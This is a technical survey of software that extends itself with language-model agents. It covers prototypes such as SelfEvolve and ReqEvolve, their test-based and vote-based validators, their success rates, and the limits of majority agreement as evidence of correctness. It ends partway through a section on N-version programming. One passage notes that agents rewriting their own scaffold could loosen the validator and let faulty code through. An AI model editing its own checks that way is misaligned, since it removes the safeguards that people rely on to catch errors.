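# Software that extends itself with language-model agents: how it works and how reliable it is

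## What it means for software to extend itself

Self-extending software adds functions to itself while people are using it. When a user asks for something the program cannot do, language models write the missing code, test it and install it, and the program then carries out the request. Some of these systems run the new code before any person has read it. Research groups built working prototypes in 2025 and 2026, but the goal of building software that changes itself is decades older.

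*AI-Driven Self-Evolving Software* (Cai, Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that began with no functions. A user asked it to check the weather in Beijing for the next two days, and an agent interpreted the request. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, run commands and act on the results. This agent looked through the saved functions, found none that fetched forecasts, and passed the job to a second agent, which wrote a short Python program, weather_forecast.py, to get the data from a public weather service. A third agent tested the program on several cases. The system then installed the program by saving the file with a description of what it does and how to call it, and gave the user the forecast. In the next message, the user was in London and wanted the weather there, so the first agent ran the saved program with the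 new city, without needing any new code.

Self-evolving software changes its own code during use in response to new requirements. Self-extension is the narrowest form of self-evolution, in which the system adds functions without changing existing code. Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari (2026), in *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve*, treat it as a preliminary stage of self-evolution. The weather request needed only self-extension, although that prototype's code-writing agent may also modify existing files.

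The validator is the part of such a system that decides whether to accept new code. In the weather case, the third agent was the validator, and it accepted the program. Suppose the program had worked out "tomorrow" from a clock on Beijing time. (Cai and colleagues report no such fault.) Every test on Beijing would have passed. But at eight in the evening in London it is already the next day in Beijing, so a London forecast requested then would have started a day late, without a crash. A sandbox, an isolated environment in which code can run without affecting the rest of the system, would not prevent this error. Fahim and colleagues run new code in a separate process and stop any test after 30 seconds, which contains a program that never finishes but does not detect a wrong date.

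To catch the wrong date, the validator needs a test oracle, which is a source for the correct result of a test input. If the oracle comes from an agent that misunderstood the request in the same way as the agent that wrote the code, the wrong code will pass the tests. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their system, where one model writes both the code and the oracle. A programmer reading the file might have noticed the clock. An unreviewed change is a code change that goes into use without a person having read it, and the reliability of such changes is the open question about all of these systems.

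### Four things a system can change

Adding to a library of functions, as the weather prototype did, is the mildest change a system can make to itself, because the old functions keep their code and an operator can delete the new one if it turns out to be wrong. A new function can still do serious damage before then. Cai and colleagues also had their prototype delete a downloaded file, and a faulty function could delete the wrong one. Later functions may also depend on earlier ones. In one of Fahim and colleagues' tasks, the system builds a function for eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a matrix) using an existing function for multiplying matrices, so an error in the multiplication would carry over into the eigenvalues.

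Changing application code that already serves users also risks regression, where something that worked before the change stops working. If an agent edits weather_forecast.py to add rainfall, it can break the temperature forecast for users who didn't ask for rainfall. The validator therefore has to test the old behaviour as well as the new, and each added function increases the amount of old behaviour to test.

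A system can also rewrite the scaffold of its own agents. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the ordinary code around a language model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair,

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ),

where θₜ stands for the numerical parameters of the model and Σₜ for the scaffold, which comprises prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changing the scaffold replaces Σₜ with Σₜ₊₁ and leaves θ alone. Such changes are usually quick to make and easy to reverse. Their reach is wider than that of a new function, however, because the scaffold holds the instructions by which agents write and check code. A bad edit there can affect everything the system produces afterwards, and if the edit loosens the validator, later mistakes get through as well. Researchers have already run experiments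 in which agents edit their own scaffolds.

Finally, a system can change the model itself by training it on the system's own experience. Ren and colleagues describe this as slower and more expensive, with lasting effects on the model's behaviour in general. Every agent that runs on the model changes at once, including any that write the tests. A reviewer can compare two versions of a Python file line by line, but has no comparable way to read the difference between two sets of parameters.

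The boundary between library and scaffold is a little blurred in practice. When SelfEvolve installs a function, it also stores a prompt about when to call it, which is a small edit to the scaffold, and Ren and colleagues count all of an agent's tools as scaffold. It still seems worth keeping the two apart, because a wrong forecast function gives wrong forecasts, whereas a wrong instruction about testing can let faults in unrelated functions go undetected.

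### Why software in use keeps changing

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist, began studying the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the late 1960s. His observations became the "laws of software evolution". *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) lists eight of them. They concern what Lehman called E-type programs, which deal with a problem or activity in the real world. Three of the laws are that people must keep adapting such a program or it becomes less and less satisfactory (continuing change), that they must keep adding functions to satisfy its users (continuing growth), and that its complexity increases unless somebody works to keep it down.

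This happens because of feedback. Lehman and Ramil (2003) point out in *Software Evolution* that installing and using a program changes the activity it serves, and the changed activity creates new requirements for the program. For example, someone who can ask a program for a forecast may soon want it to warn them when rain is likely during a planned trip.

Critics objected early on that Lehman had drawn the first laws from a single, atypical system and had not defined his terms precisely. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen later tested all eight laws on 705 releases of nine open-source projects, with a combined history of 108 years. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every project. Those two laws are enough to explain why people would want software that extends itself. The law of increasing complexity has weaker support, so one has to measure whether a program becomes harder to change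 as agents add to it, rather than assume that it will.

Lehman contrasted E-type programs with S-type programs, which are judged only by whether they satisfy a formal specification. Lehman and Ramil advised managers to give each programmer an S-type assignment, with a precise specification, even when the whole system was E-type. Otherwise the programmer's unstated assumptions become part of the program, and some of them fail when circumstances change. In the weather prototype, the agent that interprets the request does the manager's job. Setting the clock to Beijing time builds in such an assumption, which fails when the user flies to London.

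### Systems that could rearrange their parts

Researchers were trying to automate this kind of change well before language models. In 1998 Dellarocas, Klein and Shrobe presented *An architecture for constructing self-evolving software systems* at a workshop on software architecture. One solution considered at the time, described in Dellarocas's position paper *Toward Exception Handling Infrastructures for Component-Based Software* (1998), was a service that monitors a whole system for symptoms of failure and prescribes remedies from a stored set of general strategies. The service could apply a strategy to a particular case only if that strategy was already stored.

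Five years later, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the loop that became typical of self-adaptive systems. A managing program monitors other software, analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes it. People would still write all the code. Kephart and Chess, who worked at IBM, imagined an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, regression tests find faulty output in three of them. The system returns to its old version, uses log files and the connections between modules to work out which one caused the fault, and sends a report to a developer, who debugs the module. For other faults, the system would look for a known patch and alert a programmer if it found none.

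*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) defines the limit precisely. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which its designers built it. Formally, it is the set of pairs (u, c) for which the system can deliver utility u in context c while meeting its requirements and constraints. The paper's example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send readings by radio, each with three power settings. The network lasts five to eight years on minimum power and one to three on maximum, but maximum power copes with much more interference. A self-adaptive network chooses among the settings by itself. If demand rises from 5 to 20 packets a second and medium and maximum power would both meet it, the network picks medium to save the batteries.

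No setting delivers more than 30 packets a second. If the users come to need 40, the network needs something it does not have, perhaps a way to switch between different radio settings, and self-adaptation cannot supply it. Weyns and Andersson write the step that is missing as

ODD(after) = ODD(initial) ∪ ODD(new).

Self-adaptive software adjusts within its initial domain, while self-evolving software enlarges that domain. Robol and Giorgini (2026) make the same distinction in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, writing that systems with goals and capabilities fixed at design time can adapt but not "genuinely evolve".

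Even in proposals for full self-evolution, people did the programming. *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (2022), by Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, describes a system that would detect a new goal, run experiments in a sandbox and fit new components into its own structure. The components would come from "computing warehouses" stocked by human developers.

### What language models added

Some earlier programs rewrote themselves. Ren and colleagues give the example of EURISKO, a system from the early 1980s that generated and tested its own problem-solving rules but depended on its user to weed out the bad ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the rewrite would raise its expected future reward. The practical obstacle was finding useful changes, because self-modifying systems had to search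 vast spaces of low-level code and could make little use of a user's plain-language instructions.

Language models can start from a sentence describing the task. They have learned from large amounts of text and code how to match such descriptions to programs, so the first attempt is often close to working. An agent can then run the program, read the error messages and try again. Prototypes now differ mainly in what input they accept and how they check the result. *ReqEvolve* (2026), for instance, generates code from user stories, which are short statements of what a user needs that many software teams use to record requirements.

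The older designs had clearer criteria for whether a change was right. The Gödel machine required a proof. Kephart and Chess's accounting system could compare the new version's output with the old version's. Weyns and Andersson wanted an explicit description of the new domain, partly to give the system a criterion for when to stop evolving. A function written on request has no old version to match, and its specification may be one line of ordinary English, so a person or an agent has to decide what the correct output should be.

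### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of study bear on whether unreviewed changes are reliable, but some are less developed than others. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agent systems and found that controlled evaluations were common, while evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation was more limited. What each result shows depends on what the researchers measured and whose standard of correctness they used.

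So far, the builders of the prototypes have largely set their own standards for success. Three student authors judged the outcomes of Cai and colleagues' cases. Fahim and colleagues wrote grading tests by hand and reported Pass@1, the share of runs in which the first delivered result passes all of those tests. This score is more informative when the tests are thorough and hidden, meaning that the agent writing the code cannot see them. Theoretical work examines what a passed test, or agreement between several programs, can prove about a program's correctness, and under which assumptions.

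In a controlled experiment, researchers can decide the right answer beforehand. They can give an agent an ambiguous request and see what it builds, or run tests on programs they know to be faulty. The fault detection rate is the share of these faulty programs that the tests expose. Long-run benchmarks follow one program through many changes, so they must check old behaviour as well as new to reveal regressions.

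Repository studies look at what happened to agents' changes in real projects after someone merged them. The maintainers mostly set the standard, by keeping, repairing or removing a change. Reports from practice come from teams that have stopped reviewing code and from accounts of incidents. Their standard may be only whether anybody complained, and an error such as a forecast that starts a day late can go a long time without a complaint.

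## Working prototypes that add a function when a user asks

The system that wrote its own weather program has four modules, which Cai and colleagues call the Leader, the Data Manager, the Code Generator and the Code Validator. The Data Manager is an automated routine for storing and running files. The other three are agents that run on o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

### How the weather prototype divides the work

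The Leader deals with the user and directs the other modules. It can run any stored program to see whether the result meets a request, and it asks the Code Generator for new code only if none does. Wrongly deciding to reuse a program can do damage, because the Code Validator does not check reused programs again.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a growing collection of programs would soon exceed that limit. The Data Manager therefore keeps a tree of folders and files with a short description of each, and the other agents receive this tree instead of the files. The description of weather_forecast.py might be "fetches a forecast for a given city", which lets the Leader choose the program without reading its code. But the Code Generator writes these descriptions along with the code, so if it misunderstands what a program does, the description will probably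 be wrong.

The Code Generator can read existing files before it starts, and it can install outside packages that the new program needs. The Code Validator then has to check the program without being given the correct answers. To get around part of this problem, Cai and colleagues have the Code Generator write several versions independently. The Code Validator supplies inputs, and the system runs every version on them and keeps the one whose results agree best with the others. If the code fails, the system sends the error messages back to the Code Generator for another attempt. Comparing versions can catch a mistake that occurs in only one of them, but not a misreading that they all share, such as setting a clock to Beijing time.

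### Four scenarios

Cai and colleagues tried the prototype on four kinds of request, starting each time with no functions. The weather request tested whether it could connect to an outside service. The user had mentioned only Beijing, but the Code Generator made the city an argument of weather_forecast.py instead of writing Beijing into the program, so the Leader could reuse it for London. Because the second question was nearly the same as the first, this is little evidence of how the Leader would handle a request that only resembles an earlier one.

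The longest scenario was an expense tracker. The user asked for a tool that records the date, amount, category and notes of each expense, and the system wrote expense_recorder.py, which adds lines to expenses.csv. The user then reported expenses in ordinary sentences, such as "I spent 58 yuan on dinner on September 1st", and the Leader extracted the date, amount and category and called the recorder. Finally, the user asked for the total and a table by category. Cai and colleagues report that the Leader calculated these itself from the recorded data. If so, the Code Validator had no saved program to test, and an arithmetic mistake would have reached the user unchecked.

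In another scenario the prototype downloaded a code repository and a PDF article and then deleted the downloaded file. The scripts for these jobs printed no output to compare, so the Code Validator checked the file system instead, for instance to confirm that several versions of the deletion script had removed the same file. This is a sensible way to test a program that is run only for its side effects. The last request was to convert a document from Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, into a web page, and the prototype preserved the headers, lists and code blocks.

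The three student authors judged the outcomes independently of one another, but they were judging their own system and had no fixed set of tests. Cai and colleagues describe no failed attempts and don't say how many runs they made, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the four scenarios. The scenarios do show that the whole sequence from request to installed program can run without a programmer. Users can also easily check some of the results, such as whether a file is gone.

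### SelfEvolve, step by step

Fahim and colleagues published SelfEvolve six months later, in April 2026. It also writes, tests and installs missing functions, but its tests include the expected answers. All of its agents use OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a different prompt for each job, and ordinary code fixes the order in which they run. A permanent knowledge base stores the functions, a description of how to call each one, and the prompts.

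Fahim and colleagues explain the system with a user who asks for the eigenvalues of a matrix. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a square matrix A if there is a vector v, not zero, with

Av = λv,

so that multiplying v by the matrix only stretches or shrinks it (or reverses it, if λ is negative). The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), for example, has the eigenvalues 2 and 3. At the time of the request the knowledge base contains a function called matrix_operations, which multiplies matrices, and nothing that computes eigenvalues.

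**The dispatcher** receives the request and searches the knowledge base for a suitable function to call. Here it finds none, so it turns the request into a short specification, Rᵢ, with a name, compute_eigenvalues, and one line stating that the function should compute eigenvalues for a given matrix. Fahim and colleagues considered adding formal conditions on the input and output, but kept the specification simple in this version. It therefore does not define what the function should do with a non-square matrix, which has no eigenvalues.

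**The generator** writes tests before it writes any code. Programmers call this order of work test-driven development. In round i, the two steps are

Tᵢ = LLM(Rᵢ + Eᵢ₋₁) and Fᵢ = LLM(Rᵢ, Tᵢ),

where LLM stands for a call to the model, Tᵢ for the tests, Fᵢ for the function and Eᵢ₋₁ for feedback from the previous round, if there was one. A test might give the matrix above as input and 2 and 3 as the expected output. The model decides for itself how many tests to write. Because the function does not exist yet, the tests cannot simply copy its behaviour. The generator then writes compute_eigenvalues so that it imports matrix_operations and uses it for the multiplications.

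**The intermediate adjudicator** runs the function on these tests. In another call, the model reads the output and either accepts the function or rejects it with an explanation. In Fahim and colleagues' example, the test expected 2.0 and 3.0, the function returned 1.7 and 3.4, and the feedback gave numerical instability as the cause. The generator then starts another round with this feedback.

The new round also produces new tests, as the formula for Tᵢ shows, so a function may pass on the second attempt because the code got better or because the tests changed. Replacing the tests keeps a wrong one from blocking correct code indefinitely, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct. Unlike most things users ask for, eigenvalues come with a separate check, because they always add up to the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If the right answers are 2 and 3,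 that sum is 5, while 1.7 and 3.4 add up to 5.1, so one can reject them without knowing the right answers.

**The second round of tests** comes after the intermediate adjudicator has accepted the function. The model now sees the code as well as the specification, Uᵢ = LLM(Fᵢ, Rᵢ), and writes tests for error handling and unusual inputs. An example is the matrix that rotates the plane by 90 degrees. Its eigenvalues are not real numbers, so a function that repeats a calculation until the result settles might never finish, and the 30-second limit on tests would stop it. Seeing the code helps the model test its weak points, but may also lead the model to treat whatever the code does as the expected result. Researchers have studied this risk in separate experiments.

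**The final adjudicator** reads the results of these tests. If it rejects the function, it sends feedback to the generator and the sequence starts again. The system allows six rounds in total, counting rejections by both adjudicators.

Once the function is accepted, SelfEvolve **installs** it by saving the code in the knowledge base, along with a description that lets the dispatcher find it later and a prompt about when to call it. A standard Python command, importlib.reload(), rereads the module's file so that the new function is available without a restart. The dispatcher then calls compute_eigenvalues on the user's matrix and puts the result into a sentence. By this point the model has written a specification, two sets of tests and the function, and has judged the results twice, without a person looking at any of it.

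### Results on eleven problems

To measure how often this works, Fahim and colleagues wrote 11 problems and ran each five times. Four problems required a function that fits into an existing project of 577 to 783 lines, such as one that analyses salaries or warns of low stock. Three, including the eigenvalue problem, required building on one earlier function of 30 to 50 lines. The other four involved processing 50 to 100 records, such as a list of films. The researchers graded the runs by Pass@1, using their hand-written tests.

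They ran the same problems on three existing frameworks in which several agents write code together. AutoGen organises the work as a conversation, MetaGPT gives the agents roles in a software team, and AgentCoder separates writing code from writing tests. AgentCoder failed all 55 runs. The table shows the other results, and those for a version of SelfEvolve without the test-first stage.

| Kind of problem | SelfEvolve | Without the test-first stage | AutoGen | MetaGPT |
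|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting into an existing project | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Building on an earlier function | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Processing data | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All problems | 51 of 55 (92.7%) | 40 of 55 (72.7%) | 17 of 55 (30.9%) | 15 of 55 (27.3%) |

Fahim and colleagues describe SelfEvolve's lead over AutoGen as a "61.8% improvement", but 61.8 is the gap in percentage points between success rates of 92.7% and 30.9%. SelfEvolve succeeded three times as often. The difference from each rival was statistically significant even when the researchers treated the 11 problems, rather than the 55 runs, as the independent observations.

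The comparison does not isolate the effect of testing, because the two systems also differ in how they handle existing code. SelfEvolve automatically analyses the existing project and works out how to import its parts. According to Fahim and colleagues' own list of features, AutoGen can do only part of this analysis and does not resolve import paths. A function that cannot load the classes it needs will fail every test, even if its logic is correct. AutoGen's results are consistent with import problems, since it succeeded in 11 of 15 runs when it needed a single earlier function and in none of 20 when it had to work with a project of many files.

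The version without the test-first stage supports the same conclusion. It went directly from writing the function to the second set of tests and the final adjudicator, and it still beat AutoGen by about 42 points. The test-first stage added the remaining 20 points and reduced the average number of rounds from 4.7 to 2.2. The limit was six rounds, so many runs without that stage must have come close to the limit or reached it. The experiment removed the early tests and the intermediate adjudicator together, so we can't tell whether writing tests before code helps or whether any additional check would have worked as well.

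The hand-written tests varied in strictness, so some passes are stronger evidence than others. Some tests checked only the form of a result, or whether a number was plausible. One, for example, required an average rating between 3.0 and 5.0, so a function that returned 4.6 when the true average was 4.1 would pass. Other tests covered edge cases and the output for particular inputs. Fahim and colleagues also read the generated code because they knew that the tests might be incomplete. Their review makes the 51 successes more credible, but a user of the system would have to do without it.

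SelfEvolve failed one of its five runs on each of the salary, stock, eigenvalue and film problems, so the same request can produce a correct function in one run and not in another. A run could fail because the adjudicators rejected every attempt and the user knew there was no function, or because they accepted faulty code and the user got a function that appeared to work. The published results count both as failures without separating them, so they don't show how often the adjudicators accepted faulty code, which one would need to know to judge how far to trust the validator.

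### Requests in a user's own words

SelfEvolve was meant for end users, but the requests in its evaluation did not sound like what end users would write. Fahim and Ferrari, who had both worked on SelfEvolve, point this out in *ReqEvolve*. They quote a request to "create a friend_suggestions function that recommends friends from social_graph.json", which also mentioned an environment variable, a setting that programs read from the operating system. Whoever writes such a request has already done part of the programmer's job by naming the function and the file it should use.

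Their new system starts from a request such as "I want to discover people to connect with". A fixed set of rules checks whether the request states who wants the function and why, and this one states neither. An agent then writes the questions an analyst would ask and answers them itself, choosing whatever seems most plausible for the program. Here it assumes that the user belongs to a social network and wants to meet more people. Another agent turns the completed request into testable conditions, for instance that a user without connections should get an empty list. The remaining steps are the same as in SelfEvolve.

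Fahim and Ferrari wrote 72 new requests for 18 small projects and ran each four times. The new system succeeded in 257 of 288 runs, or 89.2%. A replica of SelfEvolve, which received the same requests without any clarification, succeeded in 163, or 56.6%. This gap suggests that much of SelfEvolve's earlier success depended on how precisely the researchers had worded the requests. The replica's 56.6% is not directly comparable with SelfEvolve's earlier 92.7%, because the tasks and grading were different.

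To grade the results, the researchers wrote two to four yes-or-no questions for each request instead of using tests with fixed outputs, because a vague request has many acceptable answers. A different OpenAI model, o4-mini, read the code and answered the questions. One researcher graded 267 of the results by hand and agreed with the model on 221 of them (83%). The two graders disagreed more often than the new system failed, so the figure of 89.2% is approximate. The large gap between the two systems is more trustworthy because the same grader assessed both.

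Building on earlier functions was the hardest part, with a success rate of 75% in *ReqEvolve*, against 94% for fitting a function into an existing project. The tasks that built on earlier functions came from three projects, and the one about eigenvalues had the lowest score of all 18, with 11 successes in 16 runs. Fahim and Ferrari also traced the causes of the 31 failed runs. In 20 of them, the model wrote incorrect code although it had the right files and a sound specification. In 14, the new function did not use classes or functions that it should have used. They did not examine the successful runs this way, so the analysis could not find faults that the grader had missed.

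The two systems also differ in who is involved after a function is installed. Fahim and colleagues wanted the user to be the only person involved. In the later design, the user can try a new function immediately, but a developer checks the code and logs before anyone else receives it. The first user therefore tests unreviewed code. They can see whether the suggested contacts make sense, but probably not whether the function exposes other people's data.

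### An agent that sets its own goals

The agent in Robol and Giorgini's prototype has to identify what it lacks without a user's request. It follows the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program keeps separate records of the information it treats as true, the goals it could pursue and the course of action it has chosen. The agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives, picks a goal and carries out a plan. Designers normally supply the goals and actions.

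Robol and Giorgini added a module that runs alongside this loop. It activates when the agent perceives something it cannot interpret or use with its current knowledge and goals. A language model then proposes new goals, revises the agent's reasoning and writes code for new actions. The agent tries out these changes and keeps only those that work.

Robol and Giorgini tested their agent in a simulation modelled on Deliveroo.js, which the University of Trento uses for teaching. Agents in Deliveroo.js have to pick up parcels and deliver them efficiently, according to *Deliveroo.js* by Alessandro Sartore and a fellow student, who built agents for it in a course. Robol and Giorgini's agent started with a written description of its surroundings and a few basic commands, but no goals. It found workable goals and wrote code that pursued them. But it had trouble carrying successful behaviours over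 into later versions of itself, which the researchers call behavioural inheritance, and it became less robust as its surroundings grew more complex.

The report on this experiment is three pages long and gives no numerical results, so the size of the problem is unknown. One likely difficulty is that the agent judges a behaviour by trying it, and a delivered parcel shows only that the behaviour worked once, perhaps because no other agent was in the way. Even so, the agent can check its results more easily in a delivery simulation than in most software, because it is clear whether a parcel has arrived.

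### Functions that have to keep working together

SelfEvolve stores each accepted function in a file, so it does not lose functions the way Robol and Giorgini's agent lost behaviours. But a function can stop working even if its file doesn't change. Suppose the user of the expense tracker asks for a function that records foreign currencies, and the new function adds a column to expenses.csv. An older function written for four columns may then add up the wrong numbers, and its original tests would still pass if they used a sample file in the old format.

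Fahim and colleagues did not test for regressions. They kept their tasks independent to study how the system adds a single function, and left the testing of interdependent functions to future work. The successor system does not check old functions either, although *ReqEvolve* notes that shared data and chains of dependent functions could cause a new function to break existing ones. Both systems' success rates therefore measure only whether a function works when it is installed.

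Even without regressions, small error rates add up. If every request succeeded with a probability of 92.7%, independently of the others, the chance that ten requests in a row would all succeed would be

0.927¹⁰ ≈ 0.47.

A user who asked for ten functions would probably get at least one that failed. This is only an illustration, because 11 invented problems cannot establish a failure rate for real use, and functions that build on each other do not fail independently.

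Fahim and colleagues also left out security and maintainability. SelfEvolve runs new code in a separate process, but an ordinary process can usually read and delete the same files as the program that started it. The packages that Cai and colleagues' Code Generator installs are also a risk, because comparing the outputs of several versions would not reveal what else a package does. As for maintainability, the later system looks for an existing function only once, before it has clarified the request, so it may write a function that the library already contains under another description. Someone who corrects one copy could then overlook the other.

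These success rates may be too low for a system built today. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and *ReqEvolve* already describes it as "relatively older". Newer models would probably avoid many of the failures in which GPT-4.1 had all the information it needed and still wrote incorrect code. Even with a better model, someone would still have to add the missing checks by making the system run its old tests after every installation and deciding what a new function may access.

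### Adding functions to applications that people already use

All of these systems worked in programs that the researchers had built themselves. Even getting new code into existing software can be difficult. *Injectra* (Sun, 2026) presents a tool for desktop applications whose windows are web pages, as many current ones are. The tool either connects to the application while it is running or adds a small piece of code that loads when the application starts. It can then add buttons, change the layout or alter what happens after a click. In one version, the user selects part of a window and describes a change, and a language model writes the code.

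Sun tried the tool on 38 applications on one Mac and got code to run in all of them. This means a user need not wait for the manufacturer to offer a way of adding functions. But the result doesn't show how often a model's additions did what the user wanted, or whether they would still work after the next update.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Functional Testing for Malleable Mobile Application Driven from User Intent*, examined whether functions added to phone apps were correct. From 1,000 user comments on Google's app store, they kept 34 requests that were specific enough to implement and matched them with six open-source Android apps, including a browser, a camera and a note-taking program. Coding agents wrote first versions of the missing functions, but the researchers completed, reviewed and revised the code by hand, so the apps did not add these functions by themselves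 while a user waited. Three of the researchers spent more than two months building the collection. Part of that time went into preparing faulty versions, so it does not measure how long the agents' mistakes took to repair.

The collection contained 80 correct versions and 64 faulty ones, all of which could be installed and run. In 25 of the faulty versions, the user could find and start the new function, but the result was wrong. Wang and colleagues used the collection to test an automatic validator called Aladdin, which operates an app through its screen, looks for the requested function, and compares the screen before and after using it. Aladdin rejected 57 of the 64 faulty versions, but it also rejected 15 of the 80 correct ones.

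These numbers separate two kinds of mistake that SelfEvolve's results combine. When the validator rejects a correct function, the rejection leads to another attempt or leaves the user without the function. The seven versions it wrongly accepted would have reached users as finished work. Aladdin checks only the requested function. Wang and colleagues list regression testing as an open problem. It would be a large one under their plan, because every user would have a personal version of the app and the manufacturer would have to check the old functions in each version.

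## What passing tests and agreement between programs can prove

The validators in SelfEvolve and the weather prototype accept a program because it passes tests or agrees with other programs written for the same request. How strongly either result supports the program's correctness depends on a few assumptions, which simple calculations can show.

### The agreement rule

Cai and colleagues' prototype runs N programs for the same request, p₁ to p_N, on inputs that come without expected outputs. Two programs disagree if their results, including any changes to files, differ on at least one input:

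ℓ(pᵢ, pⱼ) = 1 if pᵢ(t) ≠ pⱼ(t) for at least one input t, and 0 otherwise.

The score of a program is the number of other programs it disagrees with,

risk(pᵢ) = ℓ(pᵢ, p₁) + … + ℓ(pᵢ, p_N).

The system ranks the programs by this score, lowest first, and breaks ties in favor of the one that produced errors on the fewest inputs.

Cai and colleagues adapted the rule from MBR-EXEC, a method that Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*. MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, the principle of choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss. Shi and colleagues hypothesized that a language model can write the same function in many ways, so the probability of its most likely behaviour is split among many different texts. Running the programs shows which of these texts give the same results. In their test on database queries, an early code-writing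 model produced a correct query 48.5% of the time with one sample, and 63.6% of the time when they chose among 25 samples by agreement.

The method therefore finds the behaviour that the model produces most often. That behaviour is correct only if the model produces the correct behaviour more often than any single wrong one.

The two versions also differ in how they treat crashes. Shi and colleagues count a program that crashes as disagreeing with every other program, including others that crash. Cai and colleagues' formula has no such rule. Read literally, it would rank three programs that crash with the same error above two that work, because it uses the number of errors only to break ties.

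### A majority that shares a misreading

Suppose the prototype writes five programs for the weather request. Programs A, B and C calculate "tomorrow" from Beijing time, while D and E use the city's local time. The Code Validator tests them on two inputs, each at 8 p.m. local time on 3 May.

| Program | Forecast date for Beijing | Forecast date for London | Disagrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Beijing clock) | 4 May | 5 May | 2 programs each |
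| D, E (local clock) | 4 May | 4 May | 3 programs each |

The correct date is 4 May in both cities. But the wrong programs score 2 and the right ones score 3, so the system installs a wrong one. Running more inputs does not help, because every input that exposes the difference produces the same three-to-two split. If the Code Validator had tried only Beijing, all five programs would have scored 0, and the system would have used the tie-break to choose one.

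The rule can also fail when most programs are right. Suppose three of five programs are correct, but each treats a misspelt city name differently, one with an empty result and two with different messages. Each correct program then disagrees with all four others. The two wrong programs behave identically, so each disagrees with only three others, and they win. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) describes this weakness of strict comparison and proposes a softer score, the average share of inputs on which a program agrees with the others. If the correct programs differ from one another on one input out of ten, and the wrong ones differ from the correct ones on five, a correct program scores 0.70 and a wrong one 0.625, so a correct program wins. The softer score doesn't change the result in the table, where the majority is wrong.

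With recent models, the choice of inputs matters more than the formula for scoring agreement. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared three ways of counting agreement among 50 programs written by Google's Gemini 3 models and found no significant difference between them. Changing the inputs made a difference of up to 11.3 percentage points. The worst choice was often to use only the examples in the problem description. The best was to have a model first list kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then write concrete cases of each kind.

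Their version of MBR-EXEC, which counts agreement input by input, was right on 92.7% to 97.6% of 164 short Python problems. Most of that accuracy came from the models themselves, since taking the strongest model's first program without a syntax error gave 97.0%. On a second collection of problems, another of the models did better with one program written without random variation (95.2%) than with a vote among 50 varied ones (91.3% and 92.3% at two settings).

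The remaining mistakes follow the pattern in the table. Jiang and colleagues counted 119 cases in which one of the voting methods chose a wrong program over a correct one because the correct behaviour was not the most common. These cases came from only 52 problems, and many recurred with different models or settings. A user who repeats such a request may well get the same wrong function again.

### Disagreement as a warning

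If two programs give different results for an input with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this observation into a bound. Let E be the probability that a newly written program gives a wrong result on a typical input, and I the probability that two independently written programs give different results. A disagreement requires the first program or the second to be wrong, and each is wrong with probability E, so

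I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2.

In the London example, two programs drawn at random from the five, with replacement, differ with a probability of 2 × 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.48. The error is therefore at least half that, or 24%. The actual error is 60%, but you can calculate the 24% bound without knowing which programs are right.

The bound works in only one direction, because programs that always agree may all be wrong in the same way. Valentin and colleagues measured how often this happens with 16 models and two collections of short Python problems with known correct solutions. They drew ten programs per problem and ran them on 1,000 inputs. The programs disagreed on about two thirds of the problems where a model made errors. On problems without any disagreement, the average error was lower but still 19% in one collection and 5% in the other, compared with 30% and 11% over all problems.

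They report no false alarms because they assume a single correct behaviour. Requests to self-extending software often allow more than one. Two programs that suggest different contacts to the same user may both be acceptable, so their disagreement does not prove that either is wrong.

Engineers have long used disagreement between programs as a reason to stop. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long. A railway control system around Gothenburg switched the signals to red when its two programs gave different results. The agreement rule instead ranks the five weather programs and puts a wrong one first, even though their three-to-two split shows that something is wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a more cautious method for correcting generated code. It uses one program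 as a reference for new tests only if agreement between programs is above a threshold, and otherwise adds no tests. A self-extending system could do something similar by asking the user what "tomorrow" means whenever its programs disagree.

### Separately written programs make the same mistakes

Choosing by majority would be very reliable if programs failed independently, meaning that the failure of one says nothing about whether another fails on the same input. If each of three programs fails on 1% of inputs, independently, then two or more of them fail together on

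3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

of inputs, or 0.03%. This calculation was the attraction of N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides the output. Some of its supporters also proposed to test two versions on huge numbers of inputs without working out any correct answers, and to assume that the output was right whenever the versions agreed.

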